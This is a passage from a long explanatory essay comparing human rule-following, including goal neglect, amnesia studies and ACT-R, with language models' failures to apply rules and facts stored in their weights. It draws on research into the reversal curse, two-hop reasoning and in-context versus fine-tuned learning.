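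The psychologists Munakata and Yerys questioned whether there was a gap between knowledge and action. The usual question about the shape game mentions only a shape, but the card in the child's hand also has a colour, to which the old rule applies. This means only the test of action involves a conflict between the rules. When Munakata and Yerys added the conflict to the test of knowledge, by asking where a red cat goes rather than where a cat goes, the difference between knowing and doing disappeared.

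On this view, the child has a single representation of the new rule, which is strong enough to answer an easy question but too weak to overcome a competing rule. Children who switch to the new rule also answer the easy questions faster than children who do not, as would be expected if their representation of it were stronger.

The same objection applies to some of the evidence for goal neglect. Bhandari and Duncan checked participants' memory with questions such as "What do you do when you see a dot below the lower case letter?" That question mentions the dot, but during the task participants had to notice it for themselves and recognise that it mattered. Their correct answers show that they still remembered the rule, but not that it was as easy to recall during the task as in the interview.

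### Trying the second analogy on models

Goal neglect and capture errors suggest that a language model that states a rule and breaks it might resemble a person with too many instructions or overly strong old habits, rather than a novice. If the instructions compete, removing some of them or applying them in separate steps may help. If a habit causes the error, the model may need training on cases in which the habit gives the wrong answer.

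The comparison with overload needs some adjusting because people have to remember their instructions, whereas a model's instructions normally stay in its context word for word. If adding rules weakens an existing rule's influence, the network would have to be giving that rule too little weight when it chooses the next token, since the text is still in the context.

A falling success rate on longer lists of instructions is not enough to show this. Suppose a model follows each rule with probability p, regardless of how many others there are. Its chance of following all n rules, if its failures are independent, is

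P(all n followed) = pⁿ

If a model follows each rule 98% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all of 20 rules only 67% of the time and all of 50 only 36% of the time. This decline occurs without any interference between rules. If the rules competed, the rate for each rule would fall as the number of rules rose.

Duncan's 2008 experiment suggests a better test. Researchers could give a model the same cases under two sets of instructions, one of which contains extra rules for situations that never arise. If the model breaks a relevant rule more often with the extra rules, but can still state it, that would closely resemble goal neglect. Researchers could also check whether extra rules about similar cases increase these failures more than unrelated ones, as they do in people.

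Strong habits have a more obvious counterpart in language models. Pretraining makes some continuations much more probable than others before a user gives any instruction. If a user asks a model to complete "Actions speak louder than" with anything except "words", the instruction has to overcome a continuation that was very common in the training data. Gemma2 27B's greedy choices in the gambling problem may be another default, one that persisted even with the correct scores written just above. The cautious models in the cancer study, which named the right treatment and then asked for more information, could also have been following a default, though the results do not show where their caution came from.

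The two Pangolin tests were mismatched in much the same way as the questions and cards in the children's task. In ordinary text, replies to English questions are usually in English, so to answer as Pangolin, the model had to produce German against a very strong expectation. It had no such expectation to overcome when it only had to recall what Pangolin does. A fairer comparison would use a fictional chatbot whose behaviour has no strong competing response, such as picking blue when a user offers it blue or green. If the gap between recalling and acting shrank, some of the apparent failure to turn knowledge into action would be a difference in difficulty between the two tests.

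A model might also keep repeating an error, as Bhandari and Duncan's participants did. Its weights are fixed during a conversation, so it cannot compile a new production rule as a person can, but a series of wrong answers in its context may make another one more probable. Researchers could test this by deleting the earlier answers and asking again, which they cannot do with a person's memory of earlier trials. If the model then followed the rule, the earlier answers had caused the error, rather than any lasting skill.

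The explanations for why some people neglect rules more than others are much harder to apply to language models. Fluid intelligence is a pattern of differences among people, who all have broadly similar brains. Models may differ in size, training data and fine-tuning, so a correlation across models between puzzle scores and obedience to instructions would not show that they share the human limitation. A small model is also not equivalent to a young child, and a model that ignores instructions is not equivalent to a patient with frontal lobe damage. The term "goal neglect" describes what the model did, but does not identify which part of the network, if any, serves the function of the frontal lobes.

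## Retrieving a rule and applying it

The first of the seven predictions is that a person can apply a newly stated rule immediately, even if slowly. A language model can usually apply a simple rule immediately too if the rule is in its context. But when the rule is only in its weights, the model may recite it on request and still answer as though it had never learned it.

A person who follows a remembered rule has to notice that the situation calls for it, retrieve it, hold it in mind and apply it. The table compares these steps with what a model has to do when it answers without writing anything down first.

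| Step | Person who remembers the rule | Model with the rule in its context | Model with the rule only in its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Spots a cue, or asks which rule applies | Has to connect the question with the right part of the text | Depends on a cue in the question |
| Retrieve | Searches memory, several times if necessary | Already has the wording | Has to recover the rule while processing the question |
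| Hold | Keeps the rule in mind, and may lose track of it | Can draw on the same text at every token | Has only internal activity, with no wording to consult |
| Apply | Works through the case | Uses the rule in the same pass | Uses the rule in what remains of the pass |

### Recalling and applying in a single pass

Most language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers. In a single pass, the network turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then adjusts those numbers using the other tokens in the context and its own learned weights. The output of the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

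Every pass goes through the same layers in the same order, however hard the question is. A person who can't remember a rule can pause, try another cue and check whether the result seems right, but a single pass has no equivalent process. If the network hasn't retrieved the rule by the time it reaches the layers that could use it, it produces a token anyway. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that a model's depth strictly limits how many steps of reasoning it can perform without writing them down.

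A network can fail at a task that takes only two steps. To identify the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it has to get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If it identifies Lennon only after the layers that could have supplied his wife's name, it can't use those layers for the second step. The Pangolin test similarly requires the model to get from the name to the rule, then from the rule to a German word.

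Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* with invented facts, so that the models could not have seen the combined answers before. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question (where was Russ's spouse born?) and its answer. For the other 243, the models learned each fact perfectly but did no better than chance when they had to answer the combined question immediately. They did well when they could first write out the linking fact, such as that Russ was married to Hay.

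The order of the layers cannot be the whole explanation. Facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time, so the models should have answered about half of the questions correctly. The researchers also forced Llama 3 8B to learn the first fact of each pair in its lower layers and the second in higher ones, and it still failed. They suspect a mismatch in how the network represents the linking name. The network learns to produce "Hay" as an answer and, separately, to respond to "Hay" in a question, and the internal pattern it uses to produce the name may not work for responding to it.

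*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in small networks trained from scratch. The upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output, so they could not use an intermediate result to look up another fact unless that fact had appeared in the training data as the second step of a combined question. The networks did much better when the researchers ran the same layers twice, which suggests that the limit comes from the usual design and not from neural networks in general.

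A single pass can sometimes do both steps, though. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked about the creator of that person's favourite language, a fact the model might already know from pretraining. The model answered about 20% of such questions immediately. It could answer about 65% of the second-step questions on their own, so it still failed to use much of what it knew. It also had some success when both facts were invented but appeared together in the prompt or in the same training document.

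### The same information in the context and in the weights

A fair comparison between the context and the weights requires giving a model the same information both ways. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either put a collection of texts in the model's context or fine-tuned the model on them, then tested what it could infer.

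Some of the texts described fictional celebrities and always gave the name first, for example "Daphne Barrington" before "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The test gave the description and had the model choose among four names. With the texts in its context, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The training data had included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model preferred those names whatever the question. So this case of the "reversal curse", a failure to use a learned fact in the opposite direction, looks partly like a capture error.

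Putting the information in context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning for reversals with invented words, such as working out from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. The advantage was large again for syllogisms, in which the model had to choose the right conclusion from six statements. For example, given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, it had to choose "all troff are yomp." Fine-tuning did better than chance on syllogisms, perhaps because a model can reach some valid conclusions by simple association.

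None of these tests requires a model to carry out a procedure, but a preliminary experiment in the same paper did. The researchers invented "derivatoids", a set of rules for transforming expressions, similar to differentiation in calculus. They showed the model some combinations of the rules and tested it on others. The model again did better with the material in its context, especially when it had few examples.

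Putting the texts in the context has limits. In a larger collection of facts about 110 invented categories, the fine-tuned model got some reversals right, probably because it could work out the answer from related facts. Having the texts in the context barely helped when they gave no information about a category except the larger category it belonged to. Long contexts also caused interference, so for the largest collections the researchers included only an eighth of the documents.

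Lampinen and colleagues then improved the fine-tuning by adding inferences to the training data. A model read the training texts in its context and wrote down what followed from them. Some inferences rephrased or reversed a single sentence, and others combined one document with the rest of the collection. Fine-tuning on the expanded data worked about as well as putting the original texts in the context, and often better, even though the inferences added no new facts.

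The added texts often stated the conclusions being tested, such as the reversed sentence. The model therefore probably learned those conclusions rather than getting better with practice at working out what follows from a fact.

### What training leaves unused

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation for these failures. The title refers to experiments from the 1920s onwards in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. They ignored the food and water, but when researchers later put them back hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right places. The rats had learned something they had no use for at the time. The paper argues that neural networks mostly do not learn this way, because training stores information in a form that serves the current task.

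More precisely, suppose that a text x appears in training with a question t and the correct answer, f(x, t). The text also contains the answer to another question, t′. The network has learned from other texts how to answer questions like t′, but it has never seen t′ with this text. Lampinen and colleagues predict that:

- with x in the context, the network will answer both t and t′ correctly;
- without x, it will answer t correctly but will generally fail on t′.

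If x is "Plato taught Aristotle" and t is "Who did Plato teach?", then t′ could be "Who taught Aristotle?" (A real model would get this right, since many texts put the fact both ways.)

Their codebook experiment is the closest match to a model that can state a rule but not follow it. Each codebook assigned an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. They trained a network from scratch on documents that listed a codebook in full, used it to encode a message, or did both. For certain codebooks, they left a few of the symbols out of every encoded message but kept them in the listings.

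After training, the network could recite these codebooks and encode new messages that used the other symbols. It could also encode the missing symbols if the listing was in its context. Without the listing, its score on the missing symbols was close to zero. It could not apply the rule it could recite, despite plenty of practice at encoding, including with the same codebook.

A person would also be slower with a symbol they had never encoded because, in Anderson's theory, they would not yet have a production rule for it. But they could fall back on the interpretive step by reciting the codebook to themselves and reading off the entry. The network could not do this because it had to produce the encoded symbol directly.

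The researchers supplied the missing step by placing the relevant training document in the context, usually with some irrelevant ones. The networks then did very well on both the missing symbols and a set of reversals. The benefit was smaller in a version of the rats' task. A program learned to reach 15 of the 20 objects in a maze, then had to find the five it had only passed on the way. Seeing its earlier journeys helped considerably, but it still did far worse than on the familiar targets.

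In these experiments, the researchers chose which document to retrieve, so the results show that a model could use the information once it was in the context, but not that it could have found it. People can also struggle to remember information that they could use.

Besides the right document, the networks also needed training documents in which an earlier part helped to predict a later part, such as a codebook followed by a message encoded with it. Without such training documents, the networks scored only about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the missing symbols, even with the relevant document in context. This fits Anderson's account fairly well. His novices need both instructions and general production rules for following them, and a network apparently has to learn something equivalent to those production rules before it can make much use of a rule in its context.

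The theory describes a tendency that has exceptions. Berglund and colleagues had some success with the harder Pangolin test, which named only the company. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a chain of associations from one name to the next may have been enough for this, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low.

### Why the context is the better match for human rule use

The evidence so far shows that models use information more flexibly when it is in the context than when it is stored in the weights. That alone does not make using the context similar to consciously following a rule, as a person does. Better evidence would be another distinctive feature of human rule-following that appears when models learn from the context but not when they learn by changing their weights.

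Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, studied the effect of the order of examples, starting from two existing experiments on people. In the first, participants sorted items that varied in two features, such as the length and angle of a line. When one feature alone decided the category, people learned better from blocked examples, with all of one category shown before any of the other. When the category depended on both features in a way that is hard to put into words, they learned better from interleaved examples, with the categories mixed. Both advantages were modest, at 0.47 and 0.33 standard deviations.

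In the second experiment, people learned where to place coloured animals on a grid. Colour determined one coordinate and the kind of animal determined the other, so someone who knew the positions of a blue elephant and a red alligator could work out where to put a blue alligator. Participants saw nine of the 25 combinations and had to place the other 16. Of the 58 people who saw related examples together, 47 generalised, compared with 36 of the 60 who saw the examples shuffled.

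Russin and colleagues gave similar tasks to small transformers. A network that could learn only by changing its weights did better with interleaved examples than with blocked ones, whether or not the task had a simple rule. With blocked examples, learning the second block overwrote what the network had learned from the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Even when the network learned all nine animals, it could not place new combinations.

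The researchers then trained a network on many tasks of the same kind until it could solve a new one from examples in its context while its weights stayed fixed, an ability called in-context learning. The network placed new combinations correctly and did better with blocked examples, as people do. It struggled when there was no simple rule. When the researchers also let its weights change, the network learned those harder tasks mainly through weight changes, and it again did better with interleaved examples.

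The small network's better performance with blocked examples is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had trained it on rule-like tasks with blocked examples. The results for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are more persuasive, since nobody had trained these models for the task. With the nine animals in their context, both generalised well, did better when the examples were blocked, and did poorly when the researchers rotated the grid so that no simple rule applied.

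People and networks also share a trade-off between learning quickly and retaining what they learn. A network that solves a task from examples in its context makes few errors, so training changes its weights very little, and it does worse later when the examples are no longer there. In human experiments, people learn quickly when they can keep everything in mind, but they retain less than people who learned under a heavier memory load.

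These results suggest comparing a model's context with the knowledge a person consciously holds in mind, and its weights with what a person learns gradually. On this comparison, a model that has a rule only in its weights is not much like a novice who has just read the rule and can consciously consult it. The model has been through something more like gradual learning, but from a text that described the behaviour instead of showing it.

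An experiment with 530 people supports part of this comparison. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) showed participants a ring of pictures and digits. The correct digit was always three steps clockwise from the picture that matched the one in the centre, but participants could also memorise which digit went with each picture. People who practised on varied pictures scored 85.7% on new ones, while people who mostly saw the same picture scored 17.0%. The second group scored 97.4% on familiar pictures when the ring gave no help. Transformers showed the same split, learning to use the context from varied examples and to rely on their weights from repeated ones. But only people benefited from a schedule that put varied examples first.

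The similarity also depends on a model's training data. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) found nearly the reverse pattern in small transformers trained on artificial data, which generalised by rule from information in their weights but by comparison with individual examples from information in the context. Models trained on natural language did follow rules from the context, and larger ones did so more. Russin and colleagues similarly suspect that the language models' preference for blocks comes from the way people organise their writing. In people, the same preference may have a different cause, the limits of working memory.

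### Writing the rule down

Once a model has written down a rule from its weights, it runs a new pass for each later token, starting at the first layer, with the rule's wording available throughout. Writing the rule down therefore lets the model interpret it, a step missing from a single pass.

Written reasoning can greatly improve a model's recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding passage, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed the stricter test for 25% to 33%. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall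 directly. The researchers compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

Some of this benefit comes from having more forward passes. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy was still higher than with no reasoning, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another.

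The content of the reasoning matters more, though. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had recalled in its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as a short list with reasoning switched off. This restored most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by whether any of several attempts was correct. But answers were more likely to be wrong when the model had recalled a false fact, just as a novice who misremembers a rule is more likely to make a mistake.

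When a model works in written steps, it comes fairly close to the first prediction. It can use a rule it has not practised, and it takes longer to do so. But it still has to retrieve the rule at the right moment and then follow it.

Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) studied the first of these requirements in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, using science and maths questions that have no valid answer. In one question, Jake takes 561 club cards from a set of decks that has only 543, then returns 111, and the model has to work out how many are left in the decks. GPT-4 calculated 93. When asked instead whether the question had a problem, it answered that Jake held more clubs than there were.

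Four models each identified 10% to 35% of flawed questions when the prompt simply asked for an answer, 25% to 49% when it mentioned that there might be a problem, and 75% to 95% when it asked directly whether there was one. The last range probably overstates what the models knew, because every question in the test was flawed and a model that always found fault would have scored 100%. Even so, the models often had relevant knowledge that they did not use when simply asked for an answer.

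Ahn and colleagues argue that a model that writes one token at a time starts answering without first deciding whether to answer or object, and that starting commits it to answering. In about 35% of the 646 GPT-4 failures they examined, the model went straight to the arithmetic, and in about 25% it answered whichever part of the question made sense. In the human sequence, this failure comes at the start, when a person would notice that a check is necessary. If the model never writes down the relevant rule, it can't benefit from having that rule in its context.

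Even when a model writes down a consideration, it may not affect what the model does next. Gemma2 27B's gambling choices, which it made just below the correct scores, are one example. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) looked for the same problem in personal advice. They asked models which of ten values, such as security or achievement, they would encourage in a given situation. The models then advised the person either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning, and another model judged which values the advice supported.

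Reasoning lowered the match between stated values and advice for three of the four models. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.45 to 0.42, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random choice scores about 0.3. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Flash, improved slightly, from 0.48 to 0.50. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice.

The researchers call this "pseudo-deliberation", but a good adviser may consider a person's ambition and reasonably decide not to mention it. A value is also much vaguer than a rule about which key to press, so the study is weaker evidence about broken rules than the gambling problem is. Rewriting the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did. That is consistent with the values getting lost between the reasoning and the reply, but rewriting also had the advantage of directly changing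 the text that the judge scored.

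## Where rules are stored: two memory systems and one set of weights

ACT-R keeps facts in one store and production rules in another. The novice explanation requires some similar division in a language model, because a model can have "the declarative knowledge without the procedural" only if the two are separable. The best-known evidence that they are separable in people comes from patients with brain damage.

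### Skills without the lessons

Surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from a man known as H.M. to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterwards, he forgot events soon after they happened. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. As Stanley and Krakauer (2013) recount in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, he improved over three days, although each day he neither remembered the task nor found it familiar.

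Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) found that H.M. kept his mirror-tracing skill for a year. They also found that other people with amnesia and people with Alzheimer's disease learned mirror tracing as well as healthy people and could transfer the skill to a different pattern, though both groups remembered little about practising. In *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia*, Tranel, Damasio and colleagues report that all 28 of their amnesic patients learned normally on a rotor pursuit task, in which a person tries to keep a pointer on a moving target.

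Perhaps people with damaged memory can still retain skills because skills are easier to retain than memories of events. To rule this out, researchers needed patients who could remember events but had trouble learning skills. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, found them among people with Parkinson's disease, which affects the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

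Their task required people to predict one of two outcomes from a combination of cues. In the usual version, the cues are four cards, each of which makes "rain" or "shine" more likely. People guess the weather, then find out whether they were right. Amnesic patients learned the task normally but remembered very little of the training session, while the Parkinson's patients remembered the session but failed to learn the task. If the only difference were that learning to predict is harder than remembering the session, or the reverse, both groups should have struggled with the same one.

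The evidence is less clear than this suggests. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* notes that the amnesic patients showed no deficit "at least during the first 50 trials", so one may have appeared later. H.M. is a particularly awkward example because, as Stanley and Krakauer point out, he received spoken instructions every time and was able to use them. In healthy people, mirror tasks seem to depend heavily on conscious strategies. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* attributes over 90% of the learning to these strategies, based on where people reported they were aiming. H.M. may therefore have relied on a stated instruction each day, much as Anderson's novices do, and then forgotten that he had.

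In other patients, the two memory systems are harder to separate. Emma Gregory and her colleagues studied an amnesic woman, L.S.J., who had lost much of her factual knowledge, such as which artists made famous works. According to Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*, she kept facts related to her own skills in art, music, driving and flying.

*Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* describes a rival explanation, in which there is only one memory system and amnesia lowers the rate at which it learns. A person with a low rate could not store an event that happened once but could still improve a skill over many trials. This explains H.M. fairly well. It explains the Parkinson's patients less well, because they remembered the session but did not learn the task.

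The brain probably does have partly separate systems for these kinds of learning, but that does not establish that practice turns a stated rule into a skill. Nobody gave the card players a rule to begin with, so their skill did not develop from one. *Asking the right questions* also warns that if patients with brain damage can do a task with one system alone, it does not follow that healthy people do it that way. Larry Squire, one of the researchers behind the card study, said in a university press release that habit learning is hard to study in people because "our declarative memory is so dominant" (Franz, 2005, *Habit Leads To Learning, New VA/UCSD Study Shows*).

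### One learning rule for everything

Nobody builds a standard language model with one part for facts and another for skills. Training works out how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it:

Θ ← Θ − η∇L(Θ)

Θ again stands for the weights, L is the error, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The same update rule applies whether the text states a rule ("The Pangolin chatbot answers in German") or demonstrates it with a German answer. When people call a model's knowledge declarative, they are often describing the text it trained on rather than the knowledge itself.

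Parts of a network can specialise during training, so something like two stores could develop within one set of weights without anyone planning it. But researchers would need to find those stores in the network itself, since the evidence from H.M. has no bearing on whether they exist there.

Like H.M., a fine-tuned model behaves differently after training sessions that it normally cannot recall. The resemblance is shallow, because training can also teach a model new facts, which amnesic patients have great trouble learning. Boswell, one of the patients Tranel and colleagues studied, had among the worst impairments ever reported in learning declarative knowledge of any kind.

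The third of the seven predictions could test whether the weights hold a fact or a skill. A fact should be usable in both directions, but a skill mainly in the direction practised.

### Facts that run one way

People can usually reverse a simple association. Someone who learns the word "door" can go from the object to the word and from the word to the object. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* calls this symmetry and reports that it has been difficult to demonstrate in other animals. In *Neural correlates of derived relational responding on tests of stimulus equivalence*, every participant got over 90% of the reversed pairs right, though the pairs were made of stimuli rather than facts stated in words. Even with a practised rule, participants in the sports-schedule experiments were only a fraction of a second slower when the direction changed.

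Language models can do far worse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about made-up celebrities. Some facts put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", while others put the name first. Each fact had 30 versions, all in the same order.

When a question gave the description and asked for the name, the model was right 96.7% of the time for facts it had learned with the description first. For facts it had learned with the name first, it was right 0.0% of the time, and it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. When a question gave the name and asked for the description, the model scored 50.0% on facts learned with the name first and 0.1% on facts learned with the description first.

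The researchers added other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible. They also tried larger models, different training settings and a dataset of 40,000 documents instead of 3,000. None of these changes taught the models to reverse facts they had seen in only one order. But models can reverse a fact when it is in their context, so they do not lack the logic.

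In another experiment, closer to the subject of rules, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 models on instructions for answering particular questions, such as what to name as a favourite childhood book. One set of instructions used the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the other used the equivalent form "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". The training data included 1,000 worked examples, and the researchers tested the models on 100 further instructions for which the models had seen no example.

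Models trained on the question-first wording followed over 80% of these instructions, while those trained on the answer-first wording followed less than 7%, about what guessing would give. A person who had memorised either wording could use it equally well, since both state what to do and when. The models could use an instruction only if it put the question before the answer, as the task did.

This suggests, though it goes beyond what the researchers tested, that on this measure a fact in the weights behaves like a skill for producing a sentence. The skill runs from the beginning of the sentence to its end, as a production rule runs from its condition to its action. People have some knowledge of this kind too. Many can recite a song without hesitation but have to start from the top to find the line before a given one. Surprisingly, even the ordinary facts the models had just learned seemed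 to be like this.

If so, it is misleading to say that such a model has the declarative half of a skill and needs the procedural half, because reading a rule has already given it practice in stating the rule, though not in following it. However, word order cannot fully explain the difficulty. "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" already puts the name before the behaviour, and the model still had trouble acting on it.

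The "skill of producing a sentence" is also a little too narrow. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented family relationships. Under the right training conditions, a model trained on "A is the father of B", but never on "B is the son of A", could correctly answer "Who is the son of A?" more than 95% of the time. That requires relating "father" to "son", but it still goes from A to B. The models did much worse on questions that went from B to A, even "Who is the father of B?", whose answer was stated directly in the training data.

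So the models had learned more than a string of words. They could get from the first name to the second through a relation the text had not mentioned, but they could not easily go back. The difference between directions almost disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training texts gave in both orders. It was also nearly absent in a diffusion model, a kind of language model that does not have to write from left to right. The curse therefore seems to come from learning to predict what comes next, not from ignorance of what the relations mean.

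### Recognised but not recalled

Newer models seem to have a much weaker reversal curse on real facts. On the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues used, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of those it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. That nine-point gap is far smaller than the one in the experiments on invented celebrities. Real facts often appear in many texts and in both orders, which may account for much of the improvement.

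The disadvantage vanished when the models could choose from a list of answers. Nine of the 13 models did better on reversed multiple-choice questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. A model might fail to name the band that played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, but pick Oasis when given four options. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it.

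The model could also get the same results by checking each band in the direction it learned. Once "Oasis" is among the options, it can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk without having stored a link from the club to the band. People do something similar when they run through the alphabet to find a forgotten name. The multiple-choice results show that the stored fact can help with a reversed question, but not that it is stored in a form that works both ways.

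The same trick could explain why written reasoning helps. A model that writes out some likely bands has them in its context and can test them in the easy direction. Written reasoning raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from nine points to two. But a list of options doesn't always help. In the experiments by Lampinen's group, the fine-tuned Gemini model almost never picked the right name from a list of four.

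If a fact in the weights were a single entry that models have trouble reaching from one side, a cure for the reversal curse should make it reachable from that side. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined two cures that change what the model has to predict during training. One trains a model to fill in blanks anywhere in a sentence, using the words before and after them. The other gives an ordinary left-to-right model a copy of the sentence with words blanked out, then has it write the whole sentence.

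Both methods worked at least partly. On the fictional celebrities, the first reached 86.4% on reversed questions and the second 45.0%, compared with nearly zero for ordinary training. But when the researchers never blanked out the name that a reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell to 0% with both methods. The models could answer in the reverse direction only if they had been trained to predict in that direction. ACT-R likewise treats each direction of a skill as needing its own practice.

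The researchers also compared the networks' internal activity as they answered a question in each direction. If a network stored a fact as one entry, the two patterns should resemble each other more than patterns for unrelated facts do, but they remained far apart. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recognise the difference between a fact and its reverse. For the left-to-right model, the classifier could not tell this difference from the difference between two unrelated facts. For the fill-in-the-blank model, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same name.

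Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as evidence that the cured models stored two entries, one for each direction. Their classifier could detect only linear patterns, and they acknowledge a more complicated link between the two entries may exist. The distance measurements also averaged over only 20 facts. Still, the results do not support the idea that the cure turned a one-way habit into a fact in the human sense.

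### Stored at the wrong depth

Facts in the weights have other restrictions besides direction. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied models that had memorised two facts but could not combine them, and tried to locate the failure in the network.

The researchers fine-tuned models on facts from databases of medicine and academic research. In a typical pair of questions, the models had to name the gene or protein expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and the drug that targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). In the "chaining" test, they had to name the drug that targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer only about 4% to 6% of the single questions, so most of the facts were new to them.

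The paper defines the "Knowing–Using Gap" in two ways. The accuracy gap is the difference at the end of training:

ΔA = accuracy on the memorised facts − accuracy on questions that require using them

The time lag compares when the two abilities appear:

ΔT = first epoch of lasting success at using the facts − first epoch at which the model recalls them

Lasting success means ten correct epochs (passes through the training data) in a row. With the usual lightweight form of fine-tuning, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, Qwen-2.5-3B had memorised a pair of facts after about 11 epochs on average and could chain them after about 17. This six-epoch lag covers only the runs that succeeded. By the end of training, the model could answer 32% of the chaining questions.

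The accuracy gap was larger when the researchers taught a model 1,000 facts at once. Qwen-2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the medical facts and chained 12.4%, a gap (ΔA) of 87.2 percentage points. Larger models had much the same problem.

To locate the facts, Dai and colleagues used a method they call self-patching, which moves the numbers that represent a token from one layer to another:

1. Run the model on the chaining question and save the numbers for the first named item ("embryo" in the example) at one layer.
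2. Run the same question again, but at a different layer, replace the numbers for that item with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish as usual, and check whether the answer is now correct.
4. Repeat this for every combination of layers.

The method adds no outside information, so if moving the numbers produces the right answer, the network must have had something useful in the wrong place. Many of the most effective moves put numbers from late layers into middle ones, as expected if the first step had come too late for the second. Moving numbers from early layers into middle ones also worked, which is harder to explain by a late first step.

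With self-patching, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on chaining rose from 12.4% to 50.4%. Dai and colleagues describe this result as an upper bound because it depends on hindsight. They counted a question as recovered if any combination of layers gave the right answer, and the combination could differ from question to question. The model has 28 layers, so there are 784 combinations, 28 of which change nothing. Someone who did not already know the right answer could not tell which of the resulting answers to believe.

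A control experiment that inserted numbers from an unrelated question raised the score only to 19.4%, but the comparison is not quite fair. The control apparently moved numbers only between matching layers, so it had 28 attempts per question instead of 784. Better evidence comes from a separate set of runs in which the models had memorised their facts but never learned to chain them. Patching the named item recovered 64% of the failures, while patching a random position recovered 14%, so the location mattered and not just the number of attempts.

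Asking the model to reason in two written steps raised its score to 39.0%, without hindsight or any intervention on the network. For this model, an ordinary prompt could recover most of what self-patching did, although smaller models benefited less from writing out the steps.

The researchers also built the adjustment into training. They chose one pair of layers in advance and penalised the network whenever the numbers at the middle layer differed from those at the later one. This nearly doubled chaining in Qwen-2.5-3B, from 9.6% to 18.7%, and the model still recalled 97.8% of the facts. The two Llama models gained about a fifth. These scores are far below the 54.2% that the 3B model reached with self-patching, but they better indicate how much a single fixed adjustment can achieve.

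Together, the results are good evidence that some facts are in the network but unavailable to the layers that need them. In these models, whether the second step could use a fact depended on where in the network the fact appeared. A novice in ACT-R does not have this problem, because any production rule can draw on the common store of facts.

### Information that a model contains but does not use

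Researchers often look for knowledge inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. If the probe can distinguish true statements from false ones, or dangerous situations from safe ones, they may conclude that the model "knows" the difference. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this idea on medical emergencies and then tried to make the model act on the information the probe detected.

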